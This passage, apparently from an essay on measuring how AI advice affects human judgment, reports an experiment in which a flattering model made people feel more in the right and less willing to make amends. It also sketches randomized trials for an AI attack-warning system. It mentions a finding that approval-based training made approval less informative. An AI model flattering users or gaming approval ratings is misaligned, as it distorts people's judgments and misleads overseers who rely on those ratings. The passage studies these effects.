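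Unlike help with finishing a program, an AI's help with a judgment can change both the judgment and how people feel about it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Because the models were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally in the right to begin with, so the flattery changed people's judgments for reasons unrelated to who was at fault. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the non-flattering model was better than no help.

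### A trial for the attack-warning case

To test an AI system in the attack-warning case, an agency could randomly choose the situations in which the government receives the AI's reports, then compare the government's average losses with and without them, counting both reinforcements and attacks. If the AI were as good as the original agency, the average loss would be 6 with the reports and 10 without them. But because losses are small or zero in most situations and 100 in a few, the agency would need about 570 situations for the gap to reach two standard errors.

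The agency could manage with fewer situations, about 136, if officials wrote down their plans before reading each report. It could then calculate what the planned choice and the choice made after reading would each have cost in the same situation. This assumes that officials record their real plans.

No government would withhold warnings of war at random, so a real trial would have to use exercises or less dangerous decisions, such as which cargoes to inspect. The agency could also ask officials to rate the reports. If highly rated reports led to better decisions, ratings might be a simpler substitute for a trial in similar cases. The agency would need to repeat the check after anyone used those ratings to train the system, since Wen and colleagues found that such training made approval less informative.

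All of these trials depend on observable outcomes. Until the motives of the neighbor's leader become known, the agency can measure only whether the AI changed officials' minds about them. If the motives never become known, the agency has the same problem as with forecasting records, because a trial on cargoes can't show whether the AI also improves judgments about motives.
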